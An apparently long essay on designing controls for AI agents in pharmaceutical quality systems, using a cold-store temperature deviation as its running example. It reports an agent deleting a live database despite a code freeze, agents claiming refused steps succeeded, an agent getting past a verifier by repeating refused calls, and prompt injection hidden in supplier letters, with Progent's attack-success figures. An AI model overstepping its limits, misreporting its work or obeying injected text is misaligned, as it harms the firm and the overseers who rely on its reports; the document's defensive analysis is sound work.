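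The advantage of refusal over instruction is less certain than it appears in the table. The main scoring counted a step as done if the agent quoted its code while declining to do it, and under a more lenient scoring the difference for this model was no longer statistically significant. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, succeeded in all 32 episodes with only the brief and the conversation. For the best models, the case for an engine therefore depends on what a firm can prove, not on frequent mistakes. Thirty-two successes out of 32 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The firm would also need fresh evidence whenever the supplier changed the model, whereas it can test an engine's refusal to open a step like any other software function.

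*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested customer-service agents built on GPT 5.4 and measured the share of tasks they completed on all four attempts. On 40 telecom tasks, the agents succeeded on 25% with no workflow graph, 32.5% with the graph in the prompt, and 67.5% when a separate verifier tracked the agent's position and returned the next unmet step. On 40 retail tasks, putting the graph in the prompt reduced success from 57.5% to 35%. The verifier was itself a language model, and an agent could get past it by immediately repeating a refused call, which made it a weaker control than a workflow engine. Still, the results suggest that a more detailed prompt is a poor substitute for tracking the state outside the agent.

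When the engine refuses a step, the agent may still reply as if it had gone through. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent using a smaller model did this in 70 of 86 refusals. In the cold store, the agent might tell the investigator that it had saved the CAPA plan when the engine had rejected it. In the study, the problem disappeared when the software notified the agent of the refusal in the same turn. A firm should also take the status on the investigator's screen from the engine, never from the agent's text.

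### Errors of order and errors of meaning

These controls address control-flow errors, in which a step happens too early, without a required approval, or not at all. They don't catch errors of meaning, in which the right step happens at the right time but its content is wrong. For example, the engine would accept a "minor" rating for an excursion that is major under the procedure. It would also accept a CAPA plan consisting of a third reminder to staff, since the plan has an action, an owner and a date.

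According to Rombach and colleagues, software can easily verify simple conditions on an output, but those conditions catch few errors. A quality unit cares most about whether the CAPA addresses the root cause, which no formal method can judge. They would therefore keep guardrails to catch errors of meaning and send uncertain cases to people.

A firm can move some decisions from judgement to software by writing more specific rules into its procedures. Suppose the cold-store procedure said that any excursion above 10 °C lasting more than an hour is at least major. The software could then work out the minimum severity from the temperature trace and reject a rating of "minor". Questions the procedure leaves open, such as whether a repeated door failure makes the event worse, would still need judgement.

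Giving the software too much control can do harm. Zhang and colleagues also ran PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognise from free text that an intended action is due. When the software enforced a language model's judgement, the smaller model's score fell from 63% to 55%. The software blocked about 22 selections per run, 17 of which were correct. A workflow engine should block a step because of a fact in the record, such as a missing signature or trace. If a model judges that the cause looks inadequate, a person should decide whether to act on that.

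The workflow also depends on the recorded facts being correct. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the stored state, with fewer than one error per episode on average, success behind the gate fell from 98% to 72%. If somebody ticks "door examined" without going to the cold store, the engine will still open the next step.

### A built example: converting batch records

*From Paper to Structured JSON* (Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova, 2026) describes a working system from MasterControl, a quality software vendor. The system converts batch manufacturing records, the long documents that show how a firm made each batch, into structured data. These records mix tables, calculations, stamps and handwriting.

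Ordinary code fixes the order of work, although the system's makers call it agentic. The code extracts the text, using a vision-language model to read scanned pages and handwriting, and splits it into chunks of about 3,000 tokens. It sends up to eight chunks at a time to a language model. Each prompt includes a schema for typed output, which defines groups, phases and steps and the types of content they may hold. The code then merges the results. Three layers of validation check the syntax, the structure and its internal references, and a set of GMP expectations.

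The MasterControl team tested the system on three records of 15, 44 and 66 pages, which took about 6, 52 and 32 minutes. The system scored 100% on preserving the hierarchy, sequence and calculations in all three. Step accuracy, which measures the procedural detail inside each step, was only 75–83%. These results roughly fit the distinction between order and meaning, since the system preserved the structure and much of the error was in the content. The team did not test the system without the schema, so the results cannot establish that the schema was the reason.

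The overall confidence scores of 82–89% are generous because they combine the perfect structural scores with weaker ones. The record with 75% step accuracy still scored 82%. The vendor designed the metrics, and the evaluation covered only three documents. Handwriting recognition was about 85% accurate, which limits the accuracy of every later step, and columns were sometimes misaligned in tables that ran over several pages. Agarwal and colleagues require qualified staff to review every output before it enters a validated system. That review would be substantial work at these accuracy levels, and their comparison of processing minutes with hours of manual review does not include it.

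### Cases that nobody foresaw

Suppose the investigator finds that the calibration of the cold store's sensor had lapsed. The trace may be wrong, and no step in the process model covers that. A prompt-led agent might suggest looking for a second data logger, but a process-led agent would draft a product assessment from the doubtful figures because the engine opens that step next.

*A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) describes the conventional workflow engine as a closed world. In a situation that nobody modelled, the engine can only raise an error and escalate, and staff often respond with workarounds. *SHIELDA* (2025) describes a similar problem in scripted office automation, which can fail because a button has moved or a form field has a new name. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) proposes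 letting agents choose how to act within set goals and constraints. The paper is a manifesto, and its signatories ask for empirical research to confirm or challenge its assumptions.

Fournier and Limonad propose a compromise in which the engine keeps control of the process, but at named points an agent may recommend a change, such as adding, skipping or swapping steps. A list for each process states which kinds of change the agent may make. They demonstrate this on a small loan-approval example, which provides little evidence of how it would perform in a plant.

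The objection is serious for ordinary business processes but weaker under GMP. Escalation to a person is often the correct response to an unforeseen event in a deviation, and both lots stay on hold in the meantime, so the usual harm is delay. Section 11.10(f) also does not require a single fixed route. The firm could define an exception step that can be reached from any state, stops the agent's drafting and returns the record to the investigator. She could then reopen an earlier step or, with the quality approver's agreement, add a new one.

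A firm could also adopt the list of permitted changes but let the agent propose only adding steps, never skipping them. A skipped step may leave a gap that nobody notices, whereas an unnecessary one wastes a day. The agent must not be able to edit the list. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, points out that an attacker who can alter the workflow rules, for instance through instructions hidden in a document, defeats the enforcement.

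### One agent or several

The engine can call the same agent at each step with a different prompt, so a process with seven steps does not need seven agents. Several agents make sense when tasks need permissions that one actor should not hold together, or when the work divides into independent parts, like most pages of a batch record. Neither MasterControl's test nor the procurement experiment compared one agent with several, so this advice is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

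Each handover can lose information. Agarwal and colleagues found that a deviation narrative split across several chunks may lose coherence, particularly in records over 150 pages, and that someone may then have to check that the chain of corrective actions is complete.

After a handover, an agent can also treat an earlier mistake as fact. In the procurement experiment, a separate model call matched each user request to a step before the agent saw the request. When the researchers had another model reword the requests, matching accuracy fell from 100% to just under 98%, or about one wrong match per 44-turn episode. The agent had no reason to doubt a confident message that a step was already done, so it skipped the step. The success rate fell from 100% to 78% with the enforcing software, and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone.

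In the cold store, a firm might use one agent to search for related deviations and another to draft possible causes. If the first agent passed on "two earlier cases of human error", the second would draft human error as the cause, and the investigator might never look at the latch. The first agent should instead pass on the record numbers and the relevant passages, in a fixed format that the engine can check. The second should read the original records before it drafts anything.

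## Role permissions

The workflow engine controls when the cold-store agent may start a step, but not what the agent can do to other systems while that step is open. With an administrator's account, the agent could take both lots off hold or edit an earlier deviation during the root-cause step, and the new record would still show every step in the right order.

### Capability, instruction, permission and responsibility

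An agent has the capability to close a deviation record if the model can produce the right request and a tool exists to carry it out. An instruction is text used to tell the agent to close the record or leave it open. A permission is a setting outside the model that determines whether the quality system accepts the request. Responsibility means having to answer to the firm and its inspectors for the closed record, and only people and companies can have it.

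An agent can violate an instruction if its permissions allow the action. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his public account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted the live database anyway. The agent had access to that database, and no software enforced the freeze. Lemkin later restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This was a better fix than a more forceful instruction because it limited what the agent could reach.

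Drapeau treats an agent's demonstrated capability as the upper limit on what a firm might permit, and risk and accountability as reasons to permit less. He calls the actions an agent may take without further authorisation its authority envelope. The envelope also covers the systems and data the agent can access, the actions that need a person's approval, the prohibited actions, the conditions for stopping, and the person who remains accountable. GMP rules do not use this term, but a firm could record most of the envelope in a table of permissions.

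### Roles, least privilege and segregation of duties

Most quality systems grant access by role. The firm defines a role such as "investigator", lists what its holders may do, and assigns people to it. When somebody changes jobs, an administrator changes that person's role instead of dozens of separate rights.

Least privilege means giving an actor only the permissions its task requires. Those permissions can still include broad read access. As Drapeau points out, an agent that sorts deviations may need permission to read all of them but not to modify any. If the cold-store agent could read only the warehouse's records, it might miss a worn latch of the same make in the production building.

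Segregation of duties means assigning incompatible tasks, such as investigating and approving, to different actors. The draft of Annex 11 uses the term more narrowly to mean that people who do GMP work should not have administrative privileges. A firm needs both kinds of separation for an agent. The agent that drafts an investigation should not approve it, and should not be able to edit its own permissions or switch off the audit trail.

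Roles designed for people are usually too broad for agents. An investigator's role may let her write in any open deviation, and the firm relies on her to write only in those assigned to her. An agent might pick the wrong record because two record numbers look similar, or because a document it read contained misleading text. An agent's permissions should therefore depend on the particular record, field and step.

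### The permission table for the cold store

In this table, "draft" means the agent can save a proposal, and "commit" means changing the official record, its status or another system. The agent has no commit permissions.

| Tool | Access | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Search deviations | Read | All departments, while the agent has an open deviation to work on |
| Open attachments | Read | Freely on the assigned deviation; on earlier ones, the investigator must agree if they contain staff interviews |
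| Fetch procedures and stability reports | Read | Current versions only |
| Look up laboratory results | Read | Approved results for this drug substance only |
| Save draft text | Draft | Only in the assigned record and the field for the open step, and never over a person's text |
| Suggest a severity | Draft | Minor, major or critical, in a separate field from the investigator's proposal |
| Draft a CAPA plan | Draft | Only after the investigator has signed a cause |
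| Sign a record or change its status | Commit | Never; the investigator or quality approver does this |
| Open a CAPA and assign the work | Commit | Never; the investigator does this once the quality approver has approved the plan |
| Change the status of a lot | Commit | Never; the quality approver does this |
| Acknowledge an alarm or change its limits | Commit | Never; the agent has no connection to the monitoring system |
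| Change the agent's permissions, instructions or tools | Commit | Never; the system owner does this under change control |

The firm can test each "never" row by attempting the action from the agent's account and recording the refusal. The firm should also avoid building tools that the agent doesn't need. Many software products offer a general "update record" function that can change any field, including the status. Much less can go wrong with a narrower "save draft" function that accepts only a record number, a field name and text.

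Adding a permission later is a significant change, even if the model stays the same. Drapeau would therefore have the firm qualify the agent's permissions along with the person, version and task. If the firm let this agent open CAPAs six months from now, he would want new evidence that the whole arrangement works.

### What the rules require

In the United States, eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* allows firms to use computers in making and holding medicines if they routinely check the computers under a written program. It requires controls to ensure that only "authorized personnel" change production or other records. Firms must also check the computer's inputs and outputs for accuracy. According to Drapeau, the amount of checking depends on the system's complexity and reliability.

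For electronic records, 21 CFR 11.10(d) requires "limiting system access to authorized individuals" (eCFR). Paragraph (g) adds authority checks to ensure that only authorised individuals can use the system, sign a record electronically, access an input or output device, alter a record "or perform the operation at hand" (GPO, 2012). A single check at login would not satisfy that last requirement, because a person with access to the system may still lack authority for a particular operation.

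An agent is neither "personnel" nor an "individual". It generates what it writes, unlike an interface that copies a weight from a laboratory balance into a record, so a firm's argument that both are simply parts of the computer system could be disputed. The firm can avoid most of this dispute by following the table above, under which the agent saves a marked draft and an authorised person decides whether the draft becomes part of the investigation.

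The European draft is more detailed. According to the text reproduced in Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, firms should grant and revoke access promptly, apply least privilege, and not give GMP users administrative rights. Managers should regularly confirm that their employees still need the access they have. Only users with appropriate rights should change alarm settings or acknowledge critical alarms. The draft drew about 2,900 comments, according to Paris, so the wording could still change.

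The clearest advice on agents comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* recommends giving AI systems unique, traceable identities and their own permissions, and applying least privilege to agents (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It also suggests that firms periodically review the privileges of agents used in cyber defence, as they do for other privileged accounts. The profile is voluntary, applies to all industries and remains a preliminary draft. In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, showed that the agency was still reviewing comments and listed no later version. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use for AI in most official documents (Mondaq, *Executive Order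 Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*).

### When a quality director starts the agent

Suppose the company's quality director starts the agent to get a summary of the cold-store case. She can approve CAPAs and release lots. Many office assistants run with the permissions of whoever opened them, so an agent built the same way could do both.

Drapeau sees little reason for the agent to inherit her rights, because they reflect her role, training, qualification and accountability, and the agent has none of these. Inheritance would also combine duties the firm has deliberately separated, since one session could draft the investigation and approve the CAPA. A hidden instruction in a supplier's letter would be more dangerous, because the agent could act on it with the director's rights. The risk exists even without an attacker. Drapeau cites experiments in which agents often chose a more powerful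 tool than the task needed.

Giving the agent its own fixed rights creates the opposite problem. Megas and colleagues warn that agents may have access to data or tools that a user typically would not. If a warehouse trainee who is not allowed to see laboratory results asked the agent about the lots, the agent might include those results in its answer.

The firm can avoid both problems by allowing the agent only what its role, the person's rights and the current step all permit. If A is the set of actions in the agent's role, U the set the person may perform or see, and S the set the current step allows, the agent's effective permissions are A ∩ U ∩ S. The agent then cannot release lots for the director, because that action is not in A, or show laboratory results to the trainee, because they are not in U.

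In the running example, the workflow engine starts the agent, so there may be no person at the keyboard. The engine should then use the rights of the investigator who owns the record rather than its own, because its own rights cover every deviation in the company.

Under this rule, an investigator whose access is too narrow will get incomplete search results from the agent, and she may not realise that anything is missing. The search tool should display a notice when it withholds records, even if it can't show her their contents.

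### The agent's account and who answers for it

The draft of Annex 11 states that all users should have "unique and personal accounts". Sharing an account violates data integrity unless the account is read-only. The cold-store agent writes drafts, so the exception doesn't cover its account.

Each agent should have its own account. If an agent logged in as the investigator, the record would show her as the author of text she may never have seen. She would also have to give the software her credentials, although the draft calls for users to keep them confidential. If every agent in the company shared a single "AI" account, nobody could tell which agent had written a given text.

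The best option is to give each agent a separate account that no person can log in to. Such an account still isn't literally "personal". The draft seems to be meant for human users, since it refers to employees, passwords and logging out after inactivity. A firm could rely on another clause, which allows alternative practices if the firm has documented proof that they give at least the same level of control.

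If three investigators can prompt the same agent, they can all cause writes through one account. As with any shared account, the account's name then does not show which of them prompted a given write. Each write should therefore record the agent's identity, its configuration version, the run number, and the person the agent was working for.

The account also needs a credential suited to software. Megas and colleagues recommend cryptographic signing and mutual authentication, in which the agent and the system it connects to prove their identities to each other. The firm must keep the agent's private key where neither the language model nor an ordinary user can read it. If an investigator could copy the key into her own script, the account would no longer identify the agent.

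The agent can't be held accountable for what it writes. Drapeau notes that the FDA addressed its April 2026 warning letter to the manufacturer. Part 11 also requires written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions initiated under their electronic signatures. Part 11 Solutions' *Data Integrity and Compliance FDA Guidance* reproduces the FDA's suggested questions for firms, including whether activities are attributable to a specific individual.

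In the cold store, the investigator is responsible for any draft text she accepts, and the quality approver is responsible for the decisions he signs. If the agent overwrites part of another deviation, the investigator could not reasonably have prevented it, so the system owner has to explain why the account allowed it. The system owner should also confirm at each access review that the agent still needs its permissions, and close the account when the firm retires the agent.

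### When one agent checks another

A firm might use one agent to investigate and a second, built on the same model, to check the result. If the agents have separate accounts and permissions, neither can do the other's task, and an access diagram will show their duties as separate.

A second check is meant to catch errors that the first actor missed. Drapeau warns that two agents with the same model, search system or data may share a blind spot. If the investigating agent misses an important earlier deviation in 10 of 100 cases, a checker that misses 10% of such records for unrelated reasons would probably catch nine of the ten, but one that runs the same search with the same terms might catch none. For example, both searches could miss a record for the cold-store lot that was filed under an old name. These numbers are illustrative, and Drapeau argues the point without measuring it.

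Segregation of duties among people is also meant to keep decisions away from anyone with an interest in the outcome, such as a production manager who may want a batch to ship. An agent has no bonus that depends on the batch, but it can still be biased towards a conclusion it has been shown. A checker that receives the finished draft may therefore search for reasons to agree with it.

The firm can make the checking agent more independent by giving it the original records without the draft's conclusion. Using a different model may also help, though models from different suppliers are trained on much of the same public text. A fixed database query for the lot number would probably help more, because its errors have little to do with how a language model processes text. Even with all three measures, the checking agent is an extra check on the draft and can't replace the quality approver.

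If the quality approver asks the investigator's agent to summarise the case before signing, both people will rely on the same selection of evidence. To avoid this, the firm could withhold the drafting agent from approvers, or give them a search tool that works independently of it. As Drapeau notes, current GMP regulations do not prescribe how to separate duties among agents, so these suggestions are an inference from older principles.

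### How a gateway checks a tool call

A firm can enforce all these conditions with a policy gateway, which is conventional software between the agent and its tools. Suppose the agent has finished its product assessment and is about to save it.

1. The model produces a request containing the name of the tool, "save draft", along with the record number, the field and the text.
2. The gateway intercepts the request. The quality system accepts connections only from the gateway, so the agent can't bypass it.
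3. The gateway checks the agent's credential and identifies the run and the investigator on whose behalf the agent is working.
4. It looks up whether the agent's role includes "save draft" and whether the investigator has access to the record.
5. It asks the workflow engine whether the product-assessment step is open on that record.
6. It compares the values in the request with the permission table. The record must be the one assigned to the agent, and the field must belong to the open step.
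7. It allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide, and records the result.

This request passes. A request to release a lot would fail at step 4, because the agent's role has no tool for releasing lots. If the agent wanted to open staff interviews from an earlier door deviation, the gateway would hold the request for the investigator's approval. The firm should keep these approval requests rare, because a person who has to answer fifty a day will soon approve them without reading them.

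The record's state can change between the gateway's check and the write, for example if the quality approver closes the deviation. The quality system should therefore check the state again as it saves the draft. If the gateway can't reach the workflow engine, it should refuse the call because it can't check whether the step is open.

The gateway doesn't use a language model to make decisions, so persuasive wording in a document can't cause it to grant an exception. But like the workflow engine, it can't detect errors in meaning.

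### Progent's rules and test results

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe and test a gateway of this kind. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on the values in the call. In a slightly simplified form of the language, two rules for the cold store might be:

```
forbid change_lot_status when { true }, fallback terminate execution
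allow save_draft when { record == "DEV-118" and field == "assessment" }
```

Progent checks the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message that explains the refusal and lets the agent try something else.

Shi and colleagues built Progent for general assistants, whose tasks vary too much for anyone to write every policy in advance. A language model therefore writes a policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program called an SMT solver then checks whether the proposed policy would allow any call that the current one blocks. Progent applies the change automatically if there is no such call. Otherwise the change needs approval, which the firm can assign to a person or to an automatic rule.

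The researchers tested Progent against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. They used two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, and GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the policies. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work, and ASB has ten other scenarios.

| Benchmark and protection | Attacks that succeeded |
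|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, initial policy only | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, policy updates with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviewing the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, policies written by the model | 3.9% |
| ASB, rules written by hand | 0% |

The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. On ASB, three defences that only changed the prompt, for instance by telling the agent to disregard other commands, did little to stop attacks. This is consistent with the general argument for relying on permissions rather than instructions.

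The 1.0% result came from a configuration that approved every expansion of permissions, so it measures how well the model wrote the policies and does not test the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. Newer models are also less vulnerable before any defence is added. On Claude Sonnet 4, the AgentDojo attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% of the time with Progent.

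Permissions should be easier to set in a quality system because the cold-store agent performs a few known tasks. The firm can write the agent's policy by hand and have the quality unit approve it. Progent supports fixed policies that take priority over anything a model writes. The 0% results are encouraging for this approach, but they come from a limited set of simulated attacks, and none of the tests involved quality records.

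*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing these by hand is prone to error. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the update mechanism to relax the policy. The approval step in the current version of Progent addresses this second risk only if someone reviews the policy expansions.

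Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and attacks that affect only the agent's text. Both matter in the cold store. If a supplier's letter contained a hidden instruction to describe the stability data as sufficient, the agent could write that in the assessment field, and Progent would allow the call because the agent is supposed to use that tool.

### Mandato's signed permissions

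A gateway can enforce a policy even if nobody knows who approved it. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes solving this with a mandate, a digitally signed file that identifies the agent, the person or organisation authorising it to act on their behalf, the tools it may use, any conditions, how long the mandate is valid, and whether the agent may delegate to others.

Each permitted tool has limits on the values it accepts and can have a quota. It has one of three settings: "auto" lets a matching call proceed, "confirm" holds it for a person, and "forbid" blocks it. A gateway checks the signature and the conditions before each call and blocks anything the mandate does not cover. When a call needs confirmation, the reviewer sees the relevant clause of the mandate next to the request. The design also includes a chained log of these decisions.

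For the cold store, the head of quality might sign a mandate that lets the agent save up to twenty drafts per deviation until the end of March. If the firm used a separate search agent, the drafting agent could pass on its read permissions, but it could not grant rights that it did not have or change "confirm" to "auto". The head of quality could revoke the mandate at any time. A gateway would refuse all calls if its list of revocations was too old.

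The mandate also names the agent's model and version, so a new version would need a new mandate. This suits change control, although a gateway could not detect the change if a supplier altered a hosted model but kept its name.

Racioppi reports no experimental results, because the system is still under construction. He plans to measure delay, the completeness of the log, and how often reviewers abandon a confirmation request. One target is for the gateway to add no more than 5% of a tool's median running time in at least 95% of calls. He also acknowledges that it is legally unsettled whether a mandate counts as a legal act of delegation, and that an agent can misuse a permitted call while meeting every condition in its mandate.

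A firm can get much of the benefit without waiting for Mandato. It can manage the permission table as a controlled document, with a version number and the quality unit's signature, and configure the gateway to load only the approved version. An inspector who asks why the agent could write to a particular field can then see who approved that permission and when.

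## Limits on the sources an agent may use

The permission table stops the cold-store agent from releasing a lot, but it doesn't stop the agent from quoting the wrong stability report. A firm therefore also needs a source boundary, which is an enforced limit on the documents and data an agent uses. To set one, the firm has to answer four questions about each kind of source:

- What may the agent read?
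- What may it rely on as authoritative?
- What must it cite?
- What text must it never treat as an instruction?

An agent may be allowed to use the same document in some ways but not others. Suppose the drug substance supplier claims in a letter that the material tolerates short periods at 12 °C. The agent has to read the letter to summarise it, and must cite it wherever it uses the claim. It can't treat the claim as proof that the two lots are sound, because nobody in the quality unit has approved the data behind it. It must also never follow instructions in the letter.

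| Source | What the agent may read | What it may rely on the source for | What it must cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures and specifications | The version in force on the relevant date | What staff should have done | Number, version and section |
| Stability reports | The latest approved version | Permitted time outside the storage range | Number, version and page |
| Temperature trace and alarm log | The files on the assigned deviation | What the sensor recorded | File and time range |
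| Earlier deviations | Records from all departments | What investigators recorded at the time | Record number and passage |
| Supplier letters | Those on the assigned deviation | What the supplier claims | Letter and page |
| Unsigned drafts, including the agent's own | The open draft only | Nothing | Not applicable |
| The public web | Nothing | Nothing | Not applicable |

The agent's instructions come from the configuration that the system owner controls, and it may not take orders from any of these sources. This includes procedures, because the firm wrote the instructions in them for its staff. If a procedure requires the technician to acknowledge an alarm, the agent should use that requirement to assess what the technician did, and should not try to acknowledge the alarm itself.

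The row on unsigned drafts is meant to keep agents from treating earlier unreviewed guesses as findings. Rombach and colleagues propose a "Case Graph", a database that links deviations, batches, suppliers, procedures and CAPAs. Agents would search it for precedents, and their outputs would go back into it. An unreviewed guess of "human error" could then pass from one case to the next, just as it can pass between two agents working on the same case. Rombach and colleagues want the graph to record which document each item came from and which agents may change it. A firm could add a simpler rule that only text a person has signed counts as a finding.

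### Versions and effective dates

Document control is the set of rules for deciding which version of a document is in force. The European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), the GMP chapter on documentation, calls for the approval signatures and effective dates already described, a unique identifier for each document that contains instructions, and an inventory of the firm's documents. For medical devices, ISO 13485 explicitly requires firms to prevent the unintended use of obsolete documents.

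Warehouse staff normally see only the current version of a procedure because the firm has removed the old one, but a search index may hold every version the firm ever issued. If versions 4 and 5 differ by only one sentence, a search that ranks by similarity of meaning gives them almost the same score and can easily return version 4 first.

The permission table's condition of "current versions only" needs an exception for the version in force on the day of the event being investigated. Suppose version 5 of the cold-store procedure took effect on the Wednesday after the excursion and added a rule that staff must pull the door to test the latch. An agent that read only version 5 would report that the warehouse had broken a rule that did not exist on the Sunday of the excursion.

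Which date matters depends on the question:

| Question | Relevant date | Version to use |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff follow the door procedure? | The Sunday of the excursion | Version 4, now withdrawn |
| How severe is the deviation? | Usually the day of classification | The classification procedure in force that day |
| Do existing data cover the excursion? | The day of the assessment | The latest approved stability report |

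Stability data follow a different rule because the report in force on the Sunday does not affect how fast the drug substance degrades. If the firm approved a stability report with tighter limits on the Tuesday, the assessment should use that report.

Filtering on today's status would give the wrong answer to the first question, because version 4 is now marked "withdrawn". It could also let in version 5 too early, because firms often approve a procedure some weeks before it takes effect so that staff can train on it. The filter should instead take the relevant date, *t*, and select the approved version that took effect on or before *t* and that the firm had not yet withdrawn on *t*.

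### How the search tool enforces the boundary

Agents usually get their documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a library and puts the most relevant passages into the model's prompt. The source boundary sits mostly in that software. For the product assessment, it could work like this:

1. The workflow engine gives the search tool the open step and the relevant date.
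2. The tool removes every document whose type, approval or dates don't fit, and only then ranks the rest. If it ranked first, ten withdrawn versions could fill the top ten places and the filter would leave nothing.
3. It returns passages, each with its document number, version, effective date and section.
4. The model writes the draft and attaches one of those identifiers to each factual claim.
5. A program checks that every identifier belongs to a passage the tool returned in this run. It also checks the document register to confirm that the version is the right one for the date.
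6. If the search found no suitable passage, the program writes "no approved source found" in the field and leaves the question to the investigator.

The refusal in step 6 matters because a firm can block the agent's web access but can't remove what the model learned in training. The training data may have included a claim that many refrigerated medicines remain usable after a day at room temperature, and without a source the model could give that as an answer. The refusal should be worded as a search result, such as "No approved source found", because the investigator may know of a report filed under another name.

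The filter depends on accurate and complete data. If the search index is a copy of the document store, it can still contain the old version of a document after a new one takes effect, so step 5 checks the register itself. Splitting documents into passages can also separate a limit from its condition, such as "Up to six hours at 12 °C" from the heading "Unopened containers only", which makes the limit dangerous to follow.

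For many documents, a person can choose the sources before the agent starts. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) recommends assembling a package of approved sources before drafting, because a specification generated from the wrong source can still look polished. In the cold-store case, the investigator could select the procedure and the stability report in a few minutes. She couldn't select the related deviations in advance, because she is searching to find out which ones matter.

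The manufacturer remains responsible for the result however it divides this work. The 2025 draft revision of PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, on documentation, holds the regulated firm accountable for the integrity of documents produced or processed with AI. It also calls for enough traceability to reconstruct how the firm processed raw data into reported data.

### When a citation exists but does not support the claim

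*A Multi-Agent Audit Intelligence Framework For CDMO Quality Oversight* (Pandey and O'Connell, 2026) describes a design in which the model doesn't control the citations. Gourav Pandey, a quality lead at the drug company Takeda, built the prototype in a personal capacity to prepare audits of contract manufacturers. An orchestrator chooses which of five specialist agents receive each question. The agents cover procedures, internal audits, quality records, regulators' guidance and conference papers. The prototype can read from company systems but can't write to them.

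After the agents finish, a program checks that each claim refers to a specific document, version and retrieval path. If the system can't cite a source, it returns a statement of uncertainty. This is better than a prompt that tells the model to cite its sources because the program enforces the requirement, just as a workflow engine enforces steps that a written list only describes. When two agents' answers conflict, the orchestrator presents both sources and a person decides between them.

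The program can check that a citation exists much more easily than it can check that the source supports the claim. Suppose the draft assessment contains the sentence "The drug substance stays within specification after six hours at 12 °C", with a citation to section 4.2 of the current stability report. The report exists, the version is right, and section 4.2 contains both "six hours" and "12 °C", so every automatic check passes. But the laboratory measured only potency in that study, and the specification also limits clumping of the protein, so the source does not support the claim.

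Pandey and O'Connell describe "confidently cited but wrong answers" as the way RAG fails. Their prototype's test suite measures citation coverage separately from faithfulness, which usually means the share of claims that follow from the retrieved passages, but they report no scores for either. The prototype also ran only on synthetic records, so they present a sensible design without showing how often it works.

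In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues put 800 medical questions to seven language models and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

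Those rates probably overstate the problem for a quality system today. The models are now old, and some had to recall references from memory, whereas the cold-store agent receives its passages from a controlled library. Still, the study shows that a citation is weak evidence that the source supports the claim, so a firm should measure how often its own documents support the claims that cite them. Qualified staff could take 200 cited claims from past drafts, check each against its source and count the unsupported ones.

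Software can reduce this problem a little. It can require the agent to attach the exact sentence it relied on, confirm that the sentence appears in the document, and compare any numbers with those in the claim. A second language model can judge whether the sentence supports the claim, though it may misread the sentence in the same way as the first. Somebody who knows the specification has to read the report to check the stability claim.

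### Five correct records and a missing sixth

Drapeau's example of the excluded deviation is harder, because support for every claim doesn't help. In the cold store, suppose the agent searches ten years of deviations and returns five. Two concern the same door, and three concern doors that staff left open at other cold stores. The investigator has meanwhile found the worn latch, and the agent drafts the section on root cause:

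| Sentence in the draft | Source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The technician found the door ajar | On-call entry for the Sunday | Yes |
| The latch was worn and did not hold the door | Investigator's inspection note | Yes |
| Staff had found the same door ajar eight and fourteen months earlier | Two deviations | Yes |
| Three other excursions involved doors that staff had left open | Three deviations | Yes |
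| None of the five earlier records mentions a fault in the ventilation | All five deviations | Yes |

According to the draft, the worn latch was the root cause and a new latch will prevent a recurrence. Anyone who read the five records would probably agree.

The sixth record is six years old. An engineer filed it as "Chamber 2, leaf not seating, differential pressure alarm after fan adjustment", without the words "door", "cold store" or "temperature". He had found that the ventilation was pushing the door outwards and wearing down its latch, and he reset the airflow. A contractor has since changed the settings back. If the investigator had read this record, she would have measured the air pressure and found the cause. Instead the firm fits a new latch, which starts to wear the same way.

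The draft's error is its unstated step from "none of the five records" to "no record". The agent invented nothing, and each citation would pass an inspector's check. As Drapeau puts it, an output can be correct relative to the evidence presented and wrong relative to the evidence that existed.

In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had distributed drugs without validating the process for making them. According to BioPharm International, the firm said its AI agent had not identified this legal requirement. Checking the citations in the agent's documents could not have revealed the omission, because the requirement was missing from the documents.

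The ranking method can make such omissions more likely. The audit prototype runs a keyword search alongside a search by meaning, then merges the two lists using reciprocal rank fusion. A document scores 1/(*k* + rank) points on each list where it appears, and *k* is usually 60. A deviation that ranks first by meaning but shares no keywords with the query scores 1/61, or about 0.016. One that ranks 50th on both lists scores 2/110, or about 0.018, and so ranks higher in the merged list.

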